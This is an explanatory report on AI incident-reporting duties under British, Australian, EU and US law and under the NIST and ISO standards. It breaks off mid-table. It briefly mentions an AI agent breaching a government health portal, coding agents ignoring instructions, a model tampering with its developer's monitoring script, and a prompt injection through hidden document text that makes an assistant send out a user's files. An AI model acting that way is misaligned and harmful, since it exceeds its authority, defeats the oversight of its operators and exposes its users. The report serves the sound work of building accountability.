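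The twelve binding British provisions are all in two statutes, the Online Safety Act 2023 and the Crime and Policing Act 2026, and none places a duty on a model provider. The AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, has no statutory mandate and tests only what companies choose to submit. Developers can report incidents to the Institute, but no AI law requires them to.

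### Australia's plans since September 2026

The survey counted 45 Australian provisions on AI, but only two concern serious incidents, and neither imposes a binding duty on providers. Australia's cybersecurity rules are stricter. According to guidance from the Cyber and Infrastructure Security Centre, operators of critical infrastructure must notify the Australian Cyber Security Centre within 12 hours of becoming aware of an incident that has a significant impact on the infrastructure's availability. The duty falls on the operator, so an AI developer doesn't have to report under these rules that its model caused the damage.

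The Australian government had already decided to replace voluntary AI standards with mandatory ones before a breach by an OpenAI agent became a public controversy. In its July 2026 *Australian AI Update*, White & Case expected legislation in early 2027. In September, OpenAI disclosed that the agent had broken into a government health statistics portal in June. The government ordered a rapid review, and The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reported that laws starting in 2027 might require companies to report breaches.

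On 10 November the government published the review's 18 recommendations and accepted all of them. Recommendation 3, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including reports of "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents". Accepting this recommendation commits the government only to considering mandatory reporting.

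The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, went further the same day, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). He announced a regulator and a law setting safety and security standards for every frontier AI company operating in Australia. The standards will require companies to notify the government of incidents rapidly, and the regulator will be able to impose significant penalties. Companies must also allow independent evaluation of their models. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* adds that companies would have to assess risks and keep the government informed about their safety frameworks.

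What triggers a report will matter most. If the law uses the words "misaligned behaviour" without a severity threshold, a company might have to report every time a coding agent ignores an instruction, which could mean thousands of reports a day. But a threshold based on actual harm would miss many cases in which a model enters a system it shouldn't but does no damage. California's category for deceptive models is one attempt at a compromise, but it is very narrow.

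The review also asked for options for a "failure to prevent" offence, and for the government to consider criminal penalties for the worst breaches of the rules. A penalty for hiding an incident encourages companies to report, but a "failure to prevent" offence could discourage them, because a company's own report could become the first piece of evidence against it unless the law limits how prosecutors may use reports.

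### Why the published counts disagree

In July 2025, Wei and Heim counted only China and the EU as requiring AI incidents to be reported. Mengesha and colleagues list the EU, California and, from 2027, New York, and write that no other jurisdiction mandated AI-specific reporting as of May 2026. Their list omits China, although China's generative AI measures had been in force for almost three years by then.

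The main reason is that researchers disagree about whether to include rules on cybersecurity or online content that also apply to AI. Outside the EU and the United States, the answer changes with the definition:

| What counts as a reporting duty | Who has one |
|---|---|
| A binding rule that AI companies must report serious incidents involving AI systems | Vietnam |
| The same, plus binding rules on AI content or on public bodies' use of AI | Also China, India (intermediaries) and Brazil (courts) |
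| The same, plus cybersecurity rules that can apply to AI | Also India's six-hour rule, China's cybersecurity measures and Australia's 12-hour rule, among many others |

The broadest definition isn't very informative because it includes almost any country with a cybersecurity law. The narrowest is a better guide to whether a government will be told about an AI failure that involves no hacking or illegal content. For a company that has just been attacked, though, rules from laws not written for AI may matter more, since they often have the shortest deadlines.

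Illinois is missing because it passed its law after May 2026, and China is missing because the survey covered only middle powers. The statement that no other jurisdiction had a mandate appears to have overlooked Vietnam, whose law had been in force for two months by May 2026.

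## When do privacy, cybersecurity and product safety rules apply to an AI incident?

Many AI incidents are already reportable under laws that aren't specifically about AI. If a chatbot reveals customers' addresses to strangers, the company running it may have to tell a data protection authority, just as it would if an employee had emailed the addresses to the wrong person. These older duties are especially important in the EU for now, because the AI Act's reporting duty for high-risk systems will very probably have no practical effect before December 2027.

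| Rule | Trigger | Clock | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR (EU privacy law) | A security breach involving personal data, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours from awareness | Data protection authority |
| NIS2 (EU cybersecurity directive) | A significant incident at an organisation in a listed sector | 24 hours from awareness for a warning, 72 hours for a fuller notification, then one month for a final report | National cybersecurity response team or authority |
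| DORA (EU financial sector) | A major IT incident at a financial company | 4 hours from classifying it as major, normally within 24 hours of awareness; an update within 72 hours of the first report; a final report one month after the update | Financial supervisor |
| Cyber Resilience Act (EU) | A flaw that attackers are exploiting in a digital product, or a severe incident affecting its security | 24 hours and 72 hours from awareness, then a final report | National response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency |
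| EU medical device rules | A device problem that led, or might have led, to death or serious harm to health | 15 days from awareness; 10 for a death; 2 for a serious public health threat | National device authority |
| US medical device rules | A death, a serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause one if it happened again | 30 days from awareness; 5 working days in urgent cases | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) |
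| US order on vehicle automation | A crash soon after automation was in use, with one of several listed outcomes | 5 days from notice; monthly for minor crashes | National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) |

### Leaks of personal data

Article 33 of the GDPR puts the duty on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the personal data. For a chatbot on a shop's website, that is usually the shop, not the company that trained the model. If the developer or a hosting company discovers the leak first, it must tell the shop without undue delay. If the leak is likely to put people at high risk, the shop must also tell those people.

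Privacy rules can apply to an AI incident even when no attacker is involved. In March 2023, a bug in an open-source library let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations and exposed payment details of about 1.2% of the paying subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window. Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, partly for failing to notify it of this leak. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and appealed.

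Under guidance from the EU's data protection authorities, a controller counts as aware of a breach once it is reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data. The controller can investigate briefly first. The Commission's draft guidance on the AI Act has no comparable test, so the privacy rule is easier to build a procedure around.

Article 33 of the GDPR requires reports only for breaches of security that affect personal data. A chatbot that invents a criminal record for a real person may well breach the duty to keep data accurate, but Article 33 doesn't apply because inventing a fact isn't a breach of security. Nor does it apply when a hiring tool uses correctly stored data to discriminate. It is less clear whether it applies when a model repeats somebody's phone number from its training data. The number has reached someone who shouldn't have it, but the developer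 could argue that no security measure failed.

### Outages and attacks

NIS2 covers medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, transport, health and digital infrastructure, along with some smaller ones. It is a directive, so each member state writes its own version into national law. An incident is significant if it causes, or could cause, severe disruption or financial loss to the organisation, or considerable damage to other people, so some near misses count.

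NIS2's list of sectors does not include AI developers, but it does include cloud computing companies, and a developer that sells access to a hosted model may well be one. The Commission's detailed rules for cloud providers treat 30 minutes of complete unavailability as a significant incident, as well as the actual or possible theft of trade secrets. Model weights are very likely trade secrets, so a developer covered by NIS2 would have to warn the authorities within 24 hours if its weights were stolen. California's law does not require a report of a theft that injures nobody, and it is debatable whether the AI Act does.

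Banks, insurers and investment firms report under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) instead of NIS2. An IT incident, whether or not it involves AI, is major under DORA if it affects critical services and meets one of two further tests. The first is malicious, unauthorised access that may lead to data losses. The second is crossing at least two thresholds from a list that includes more than two hours' downtime of a service supporting an important function, more than 100,000 affected clients, and costs to the company of over €100,000.

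The Cyber Resilience Act covers makers of hardware and software products, and its reporting duty began on 11 September 2026. For example, if attackers use hidden text in a document to make a desktop coding assistant send them the user's files, the maker must give a warning within 24 hours of finding out. A final report is due 14 days after a fix becomes available. For a severe incident that doesn't involve an exploited flaw, the final report is due one month after the 72-hour notification.

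Unlike the AI Act's high-risk rules, this duty also covers products that were on sale before it began. It doesn't cover medical devices or cars, and a service that people use only through a website generally falls under NIS2, if it falls under either. On the eve of the deadline, *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), an announcement by the German digital industry association Bitkom, reported that only three in ten companies were prepared.

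All three laws apply only when something has gone wrong with the security or functioning of a network, a product or data. An AI system that runs normally but gives bad answers will often not meet that condition.

### Medical devices

Medical device rules cover bad answers from an AI system because they concern what happens to the patient. Under Article 87 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation, a manufacturer must report a serious incident if a link between the incident and its device is established or reasonably possible. The incident may be a malfunction, a drop in performance, misleading instructions, or a user's mistake that the design made likely.

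The regulation also covers events that "might have led" to death or serious harm. If an AI triage tool rates a heart attack as low risk and a nurse overrules it in time, the manufacturer probably has to report the error. The AI Act would not require a report, since nobody was hurt. Article 88 of the regulation also requires manufacturers to report a statistically significant rise in less serious incidents that could make a device's risks outweigh its benefits. A diagnostic model that slowly gets worse as a hospital's patients or scanners change could trigger this duty, even if no single failure is serious.

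In the United States, the manufacturer normally has 30 days to report. The limit drops to five working days if the manufacturer must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health, or if the FDA asks. Hospitals must also report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days, and serious injuries to the manufacturer. Under the FDA's regulation, the ordinary 30-day period starts when any of the manufacturer's employees becomes aware of the event, even if its lawyers haven't been told.

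These rules apply only to software that is legally a medical device. US law exempts some tools that support a clinician's decision if the clinician can independently review the basis for the recommendation. A general chatbot that a patient uses at home is usually not a device either, even if its advice is just as dangerous as a device's.

### Crashes involving automated driving

NHTSA, the American vehicle safety regulator, issued a Standing General Order in June 2021 that requires companies to report certain crashes. It covers automated driving systems, which drive without needing human supervision, and driver-assistance systems, which steer and control speed while the driver watches the road.

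The current thresholds come from an amendment that took effect in June 2025. Companies must report a crash within five days, up from one day before the amendment, if the system was in use at any point in the 30 seconds before the crash and the crash involved a death, a trip to hospital for treatment, an airbag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, companies also send monthly reports of lesser crashes with more than $1,000 of property damage. NHTSA no longer requires reports of driver-assistance crashes in which the only qualifying outcome was a towed vehicle.

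The order doesn't require anyone to decide whether the automation caused the crash, so a crash can be reportable even if another driver hit the robotaxi from behind at a red light. This leads to many reports in which the software wasn't at fault, but it avoids the disputes over causation that could delay a report under the EU AI Act.

NHTSA's first public release, in June 2022, covered about ten months of reporting and contained 392 crashes involving driver assistance and 130 involving automated driving. The total has since grown into the thousands. These counts are a poor basis for ranking manufacturers because the reports don't include miles driven, several companies may report the same crash, and a manufacturer whose cars automatically transmit crash data learns of far more crashes than one that relies on customer complaints.

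The reports have helped open investigations. In October 2024, NHTSA began examining Tesla's Full Self-Driving software in about 2.4 million cars after it identified four reports of crashes in fog, sun glare or airborne dust. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. Any police force would have found it hard to notice a pattern of four crashes among so many cars.

They have also led to penalties for bad reporting. In October 2023, a car in San Francisco knocked a woman into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. Cruise's initial reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, and in September 2024 the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. In August 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla because many of its reports had arrived months after the crashes. Tesla attributed the delays to a problem with its data collection,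 which it said it had fixed.

This crash-reporting duty is perhaps the closest thing outside AI law to a working model for AI incident reporting, because it has a simple trigger, public data and a regulator that reads the reports. But it depends on crashes being easy to recognise, and most AI harms have no sign as clear as a deployed airbag.

### The American rule on critical infrastructure

Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022, but its main reporting duty still isn't in force because the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) must first finish a detailed rule. CISA proposed one in April 2024 but missed the legal deadline of October 2025 to finish it. A shutdown at its parent department also disrupted the schedule, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September*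 (2026).

The final CIRCIA rule went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still pending on 10 November (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). Once it takes effect, covered organisations will have 72 hours to report an incident after they reasonably believe it has occurred, and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. Until then, only federal civilian agencies must report to CISA, but other organisations may do so voluntarily.

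Many comments on the proposal asked for a narrower scope and better alignment with other federal rules. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that "a lot of attention" had gone into aligning the rules, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

The rule may cover few AI failures that involve no intrusion. The underlying statute defines an incident as something that jeopardises information or a system "without lawful authority". That would probably include an AI agent that breaks into a power company's network, but probably not a forecasting model that the company installed itself and whose error causes a blackout. CISA's new voluntary form, which Mascellino describes, lists malware, social engineering, hacking techniques and insider threats as things an incident might involve. A company whose own agent had acted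 in unintended ways would have to select hacking techniques, insider threat or both.

### How the older rules fit with the AI Act

Under the exceptions in Article 73 of the AI Act, only breaches of fundamental rights have to be reported under the Act. This avoids duplicate reports as long as another law covers the event.

The medical device rules cover deaths and injuries, have nearly the same deadlines as the AI Act, and include some near misses that the AI Act leaves out.

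The fit is worse for critical infrastructure. Suppose a road authority builds its own AI system to set speed limits on a motorway. The system sets too high a limit in fog, and three people die in a pile-up. NIS2 requires a report of events that compromise data or network-based services, but here the software was available, nobody had tampered with it, and it worked as designed. If NIS2 counts as "equivalent", the authority doesn't have to report the deaths under the AI Act, and may not have to report them under NIS2 either. The wording of Article 73 allows this reading because it compares the provider's duties, not the harms they cover. A regulator could avoid this result by holding that duties are equivalent only for events that both laws cover, which seems closer to the purpose of the exception.

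The AI Act leaves data protection law intact, so an AI incident that exposes personal data can require a report under both the AI Act and the GDPR. In its November 2025 proposal *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the European Commission announced joint guidelines with the data protection authorities on how the two laws interact, and separate guidelines on the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act.

### What became of the single entry point

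In November 2025 the Commission proposed that companies send all these reports through one EU website, which ENISA would run. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* repeats the proposal's slogan, "report once, share many". The proposal is part of a second Digital Omnibus, on data and cybersecurity, separate from the AI omnibus that became law in July 2026.

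The plan mainly changed where companies would report. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* explains that NIS2's triggers, content requirements and deadlines would stay the same, and the portal would forward each notification to the right national body. The exception was the GDPR, where the Commission wanted to extend the deadline to 96 hours and require notification only of breaches likely to cause a high risk, according to Bird & Bird's *Digital Omnibus package*.

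The portal was to cover NIS2, the GDPR, DORA, the Cyber Resilience Act and two narrower laws, according to Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus and incident reporting*. The AI Act was not on that list. *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026), from the industry association DIGITALEUROPE, asked legislators to add it and to adopt a single template and aligned deadlines. Without a shared template and deadlines, a company using the portal would still have had to fill in several forms, each due at a different time.

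Agence Europe's *Trade secrets rules on cookies and reporting of cyber incidents* reports that several member states objected to the portal because they considered it complex and feared it could endanger information systems and national security. That fear is understandable, since a single database of unresolved security incidents across Europe would be a very attractive target for attackers.

By May the Council was working on a replacement. Under the draft in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), ENISA would run only an "information point", which would help a company work out which reports it must file and direct it to a national website. The draft expressly bars it from accepting or storing notifications. The Council was due to agree its position in June, but a group of states led by Germany asked for more time, according to AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus*.

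The Council settled its position on 21 October 2026. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports that it kept the May draft's main idea of one national entry point in each member state plus the EU information point. The text also includes provisions on cross-border incidents, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The May draft appears to replace the Commission's 96-hour GDPR deadline with the existing 72 hours, but the October text proposes 96 hours, according to Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026).

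None of this is law. The Council can't begin negotiating with the European Parliament until the Parliament adopts its own position, which is expected in February 2027, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026). Those talks could restore the original portal, though Agence Europe reports that more than a dozen member states, including Germany, France and Spain, supported a compromise with an information point instead.

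If the higher GDPR threshold for reporting breaches becomes law, controllers will report fewer small leaks from AI systems to authorities, though they would still have to keep an internal record of every breach. If a fault in one chatbot exposed a little data at each of 200 companies, each company might consider its own breach too minor to report, and no authority would see the total.

### A bank's credit assistant

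Suppose an EU bank has built an AI assistant that discusses loans with customers and scores their applications. The assistant runs on a cloud company's servers.

At 10:00 on Tuesday 9 February 2027, the bank confirms that the assistant has been showing customers the salaries and debts of 2,000 other applicants. Engineers start to repair it. At 14:00 the cloud company's service fails, and the assistant is down until 14:00 on Wednesday. The bank treats the leak and the outage as one incident. At 16:00 on Tuesday, after two hours of downtime with no sign of it ending, the bank classifies the incident as major because lending is a critical service and the incident crosses the thresholds for data losses and downtime.

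| Latest time | Who reports | What | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 9 February, 20:00 | Bank | First DORA notification | Financial supervisor |
| Wednesday 10 February, 14:00 | Cloud company | NIS2 early warning | National response team or authority |
| Friday 12 February, 10:00 | Bank | GDPR notification | Data protection authority |
| Friday 12 February, 14:00 | Cloud company | NIS2 incident notification | National response team or authority |
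| Friday 12 February, 20:00 | Bank | DORA intermediate report | Financial supervisor |
| Friday 12 March | Bank | Final DORA report | Financial supervisor |
| Friday 12 March | Cloud company | Final NIS2 report | National response team or authority |

The table assumes that the cloud company noticed the outage at once and that both companies use all the time they are allowed. The bank must also tell the 2,000 applicants about the leak without undue delay, because exposed salaries and debts probably put them at high risk of fraud. DORA separately requires the bank to inform clients if the incident affects their financial interests, and neither duty has a fixed deadline.

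If customers use the assistant through the bank's mobile app, the app and its servers may count as a digital product under the Cyber Resilience Act. The bank would then also have to send a warning to the national response team and ENISA by 10:00 on Wednesday. The model's developer may have to report to the AI Office if the assistant uses one of the most capable general-purpose models and that model contributed to the leak.

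The bank has no duty to report under Article 73 in February 2027. If the same leak happened a year later, credit scoring would be a high-risk use, but DORA would probably count as imposing an equivalent reporting duty, so the bank would have to report to the AI Act authority only if the leak breached fundamental rights. Under the Commission's draft, the breach would have to be large-scale, and it is unclear whether 2,000 people are enough.

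Suppose the assistant had also been scoring applicants from certain neighbourhoods too low for the previous eight months. In February 2027, none of these rules would require the bank to report that. No data leaked and no service stopped, so neither the GDPR's breach rule nor DORA would apply. The rejected applicants could sue for discrimination if they found out. From December 2027, the AI Act could require a report if the old system has changed enough to fall under the new rules.

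Some smaller harms also go unreported. If the assistant wrongly told a customer that she could miss two repayments without a penalty, the bank wouldn't have to report her loss to any authority. If a family lost a house because the bank couldn't approve their loan on Tuesday, the supervisor will hear about the outage, but DORA's cost threshold counts the bank's losses, not the family's. And if a tester using invented customers had found the leak a week before launch, the bank could have fixed it without telling any authority. That would be true even if other banks were about to launch assistants with the same fault.

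## What do the NIST framework and international standards ask organisations to do?

Voluntary standards deal mostly with work such as recording near misses, looking for their causes and checking other products for the same fault. A bank that finds a data leak while testing a product can do all of this even if there is no authority to report the leak to. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a presentation by an association of large AI developers, distinguishes incident response (containing a problem and recovering from it) from incident reporting (formally notifying an authority within a set time). It treats information sharing, the continuing exchange of safety knowledge between companies, researchers and governments, as a third activity.

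The NIST and ISO standards cover incident response in some detail and information sharing more loosely, but leave reporting almost entirely to the law. The Forum warns against assuming that a reporting mandate can substitute for the ability to respond. This is a good argument for having such standards, because a company that can't detect or diagnose a failure will have little to report.

### The four functions of the NIST framework

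NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 for any organisation that builds, buys or uses AI. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides the work into four functions:

- Govern: set policies, assign responsibilities and build a culture in which people take risks seriously
- Map: work out what a system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong
- Measure: test the system and track the risks over time
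- Manage: decide what to do about the risks, and respond when something goes wrong

A company that sells recruitment software would use Map to identify the risk that the software rejects qualified women, and Measure to compare rejection rates for men and women. Under Manage, it would fix or withdraw the software. Under Govern, it would decide beforehand who can order a withdrawal.

NIST divides the functions into 72 outcomes, each a short statement of a result. It states that the outcomes are not a checklist and that organisations may choose among them, so a company can truthfully say it uses the framework while skipping every outcome on incidents.

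### The outcomes that concern incidents

Six outcomes relate most directly to incidents. NIST's core text doesn't specify how an organisation can prove it has met them, so the last column lists evidence that would reasonably convince an outsider.

| Outcome | What it calls for | Convincing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GOVERN 4.3 | Practices that make it possible to test AI, identify incidents and share information | Test results, a written definition of an incident, and examples of warnings that staff passed on |
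| GOVERN 6.2 | Contingency plans for failures in high-risk data or AI systems from other companies | A list of suppliers, a fallback that staff have tried out, and contract terms on urgent notice |
| MANAGE 2.3 | Responding to and recovering from a risk that nobody had identified before | A dated record of one such case, or of a realistic drill |
| MANAGE 2.4 | The means, and clear responsibility, for overriding or switching off a system that behaves inconsistently with its intended use | Named people who hold that authority, including at weekends, and the results of a shutdown test |
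| MANAGE 4.1 | A monitoring plan for systems in use, covering user feedback, appeals, incident response, recovery and later changes | The plan, recent monitoring data, and complaints with a note of what the company did about each |
| MANAGE 4.3 | Telling "relevant AI actors", including affected communities, about incidents and errors, and documenting how the company tracked and resolved them | Copies of the notices, and incident files from first alert to closure |

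The wording of these outcomes affects how much proof they need. GOVERN 4.3 requires only that practices are "in place", which a policy document can partly show. MANAGE 4.3 also requires the organisation to have followed its processes, which only records of real cases or drills can show.

NIST's companion Playbook suggests actions for each outcome. myctrl.tools' *MANAGE-4.3*, which reproduces explanatory text for that outcome, lists points worth documenting: how the error was found, which incidents relate to it, whether the company has repaired it, and how the repair can reach everyone affected. The last point matters because a vendor may fix its recruitment software while some customers keep running the old version for months. The Playbook also suggests keeping a database of errors, near misses and incidents, with their severity and the company's response. Few laws on AI incidents require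 similar records of near misses.

MANAGE 2.4 can be the hardest outcome to meet for AI agents. A shutdown procedure that depends on an engineer noticing a problem and finding the right password may work for recruitment software but fail for an agent that carries out hundreds of actions a minute. Pustozerova and colleagues point to two international standards that help. ISO/IEC TS 8200 covers how to make an AI system controllable from outside. It allows for controllers that aren't human, because human operators often can't observe or interpret changes inside a system in time. ISO/IEC 42105, from 2026, covers how people can oversee AI systems in operation.

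### No deadline, no threshold, no recipient

The NIST framework sets no deadline for telling anyone about an incident and no threshold for how serious an incident must be, and it names no authority to receive reports. A company decides which AI actors are "relevant" under MANAGE 4.3, and it could tell its customers about a fault eight months after finding it without clearly departing from the text.

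GOVERN 1.1 calls for organisations to understand, manage and document the legal requirements that apply to their AI. A frontier developer that follows this will write California's 15-day limit into its incident procedure, although the limit comes from California law rather than from NIST.

This openness is sensible in a framework meant for hospitals, banks and AI laboratories, since no single deadline would suit all of them. But it also means that when a company says it follows the NIST framework, an outsider learns almost nothing about whether or when it would disclose an incident.

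### The Generative AI Profile

A profile applies the general framework to one technology or industry. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page dates the Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1) to 26 July 2024. The profile lists incident disclosure as one of its four main concerns, along with governance, testing before release, and tracing where content came from.

The profile's suggestions on incidents are more concrete than the framework's. Under GOVERN 4.3, it proposes that organisations set a minimum list of fields for incident reports, such as who reported the incident, which system was involved, when it happened, what its effects were and whom it affected. Under MANAGE 2.4, it suggests procedures for escalating an incident to the organisation's risk management authority once the incident meets the organisation's own criteria for switching a system off. Under MANAGE 4.3, it recommends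 tracking near misses, reviewing each response afterwards, and reporting incidents where the law requires it. It cites the American rules on health data breaches and automated vehicle crashes as examples of such laws.

Those examples show that the profile is dated. In 2024, NIST observed that no formal channels existed for reporting AI incidents and pointed organisations to public databases instead. California has since opened a formal channel for frontier developers.

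### What NIST has added since 2025

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told NIST to work with industry to include AI in the standards that incident response teams use. Raunak and Cihon (2026) set out NIST's first response in *AI Incident Management*, presented at a workshop in May 2026, and proposed two categories of incident. An "AI cybersecurity incident" is an attack on an AI system, such as the theft of a model or the poisoning of its training data. An "AI-induced incident" is harm caused by the use or failure of an AI system without a breach of its security. Their examples of AI-induced incidents include criminals using a model to help build a bioweapon and a chatbot encouraging self-harm.

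NIST planned separate work on each category. For AI-induced incidents, it planned to concentrate on harm to national security and public safety. Biased recruitment software would probably fall outside both categories of work, because nobody attacked it and it doesn't threaten public safety. Yet bias is the sort of harm a company is least likely to notice without a good procedure.

The workshop drew more than 400 participants, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which announced a report on it in November. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that American federal agencies now use for AI in general. Three years after the framework first called for incident processes, NIST still listed clearer responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as future work, along with updates to its cybersecurity guidance and new resources for model developers.

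Guidance for companies that train and test AI agents arrived sooner. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), published in October, sets out ten voluntary practices in five stages:

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | Build technical controls; get staff and the organisation ready |
| Detect | Monitor for unexpected activity; check and secure the monitors themselves |
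| Respond | Collect, keep and analyse evidence; stop the unwanted activity |
| Recover | Verify and strengthen containment before the agent resumes work |
| Report | Coordinate with affected parties; notify the government; share information publicly |

*Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (gHale, 2026) introduces the "SI control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the policies, controls or security measures its operator had set. The definition covers incidents during development and testing as well as use, including those that affect nobody outside the company. The paper defines a near miss as an event that didn't become a control incident but carried a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so".

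The October practices cover many more incidents than state law does. If a model tampers with its developer's monitoring script, California requires a report only if the episode demonstrates a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Under the October practices, the tampering is a control incident as long as the action was significant. It would not be one if an outside attacker had planted the instruction in a web page that the model read, because an action directed by an adversary does not count as "uninstructed". A developer may need days to analyse its logs and tell the two cases apart, so it would do well to preserve the same evidence for both.

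The practices go further than the 2023 framework in naming the government as a recipient. A company can still decline to follow them.

NIST is also developing two narrower profiles. The Cyber AI Profile covers the cybersecurity of AI, and its preliminary draft of December 2025 received more than 1,400 comments (NIST, 2026). The other profile is for operators of critical infrastructure and had reached the concept note stage by April 2026.

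On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of version 2.0 of the framework for public comment, under the name SI Risk Management Framework. The draft keeps the functions Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Version 1.0 remains the finished text until NIST completes version 2.0.

### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, roles and checks through which an organisation runs its AI work. An independent body can audit an organisation against the standard and issue a certificate, which isn't possible with the NIST framework. Its requirements therefore use "shall", and a company that wants the certificate can't choose which ones to follow. The company may leave out individual controls in Annex A, but must justify each omission in a statement of applicability.

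Several controls concern incidents. Control A.3.3, on reporting of concerns, requires a process for people to raise worries about the organisation's role in an AI system. The accompanying guidance recommends confidentiality or anonymity, protection from reprisals, qualified staff with power to investigate, and timely escalation to management. California's law requires a similar process, but only of large frontier developers and only for employees who deal with catastrophic risk. Control A.8.3, on external reporting, requires a way for interested parties outside the organisation, such as a rejected job applicant, to report harmful effects.

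The control on event logs (A.6.2.8) requires the organisation to decide at which stages a system records events, and at a minimum to record them while the system is in use. The standard sets no retention period comparable to the six months in the EU AI Act.

Control A.8.4 (Communication of incidents) requires a documented plan for telling users about incidents. According to the guidance, laws and contracts may determine which incidents the organisation must communicate, how soon, in what detail and to which authorities. Like the NIST framework, the standard sets no deadline, threshold or recipient of its own, so a plan that gives no specific timeframe for telling users might comply.

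Under Clause 10.2, an organisation that finds a nonconformity must correct it, deal with the consequences, look for the cause, check whether similar problems exist elsewhere and later review whether the correction worked. It must also keep records. This duty to learn from mistakes goes further than California's law, which doesn't require an investigation.

However, a nonconformity is a failure to meet a requirement of the standard or of the organisation's own system, so it can occur without an incident, as when an engineer skips a monthly log review and nothing goes wrong. A company could also argue that an incident involved no nonconformity, for example if the recruitment software discriminated in a way that the risk assessment had missed, even though everyone had followed the procedures. A careful company will run the clause 10.2 process in both cases.

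A NIST crosswalk matches the framework's outcomes to parts of ISO/IEC 42001, which can save some work for organisations that follow both. For example, it links GOVERN 6.2, on failures in other companies' systems, to the guidance on allocating responsibilities between an organisation and its partners and suppliers.

### What an auditor checks

Certification auditors usually read an organisation's documents first, then visit to interview staff and sample records to see whether it does what it has written down. They return each year for a shorter check and carry out a fuller one every three years. An organisation with a serious nonconformity can't get its certificate until it has dealt with the problem.

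Suppose an auditor visits the company that sells the recruitment software. She might pick one complaint from March and ask to see everything that happened to it:

- when the complaint arrived, and through which channel
- who judged its severity, and against what criteria
- which logs the company kept from that week
- whether anyone told the employers who use the software, as the company's plan requires
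- what the company found to be the cause, and how it checked that the fix worked

She might also ask a junior engineer how to raise a concern anonymously. If the engineer has never heard of the reporting channel, the company has a problem even if its written policy is good.

An audit like this can reveal that a company ignores its own procedure, but it is much less likely to reveal an incident the company never recorded, because the auditor samples from the company's files. A certificate also doesn't mean that the software is safe or fair, and it may cover only one office or product line, so a buyer should check its scope. Agarwal and Nene found that AI incident reporting lacked certification mechanisms in most jurisdictions. ISO/IEC 42001 only partly fills that gap, because its certificate covers the whole management system and incident handling is a small part of it.

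### General standards for security incidents

Most organisations already have a procedure for cyberattacks, and it makes sense to build on it for AI incidents. NIST's main guide to incident response is Special Publication 800-61. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) traces the guide's history from 2004 to Revision 3 in 2025. Older versions helped organisations set up incident response as a new function. Revision 3 treats it as part of managing cybersecurity generally and follows the structure of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. That framework's outcomes include prioritising incidents, escalating them "as needed", preserving evidence and notifying the people who need to know.

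ISO/IEC 27035, the international equivalent, divides incident management into five phases: planning, detecting and reporting, assessing and deciding, responding, and learning lessons. It also distinguishes an event, which may indicate that something is wrong, from an incident, which someone has assessed and confirmed as potentially harmful. This distinction is useful for AI, where there will be many odd outputs but few real incidents. A company can require staff to report every suspicious event internally and leave a trained team to decide which are incidents.

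These standards fit attacks on AI better than harm caused by AI. Pustozerova and colleagues explain that security reporting normally assumes an attacker who exploits a weakness, with the system's operator as the victim. When recruitment software discriminates, there is no attacker, and the victims are applicants unknown to the vendor. A security team that follows ISO/IEC 27035 exactly could close a discrimination complaint after confirming that nobody had broken into the system.

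A newer general standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Software and systems engineering — Incident management* (May 2026), is less tied to security. It applies to all kinds of software and systems, and covers defects found during development as well as problems in operation. It isn't written for AI, but its scope would include a fault that a tester finds in an AI system before launch.

### The OECD's common reporting framework

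The NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 call for organisations to document incidents but give little detail on what each record should contain. The OECD's common reporting framework, published in February 2025, sets out 29 criteria for reports, covering the incident itself, the type and severity of harm, the people affected, the industry, the data and model involved, and the task the system was performing. Only a few are mandatory, so someone with limited knowledge can still file a usable report.

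The OECD wanted reports from different countries to be comparable, whereas the European Commission's draft template for high-risk systems serves a single legal duty. The contents differ accordingly:

| | OECD framework | Commission's draft template |
|---|---|---|
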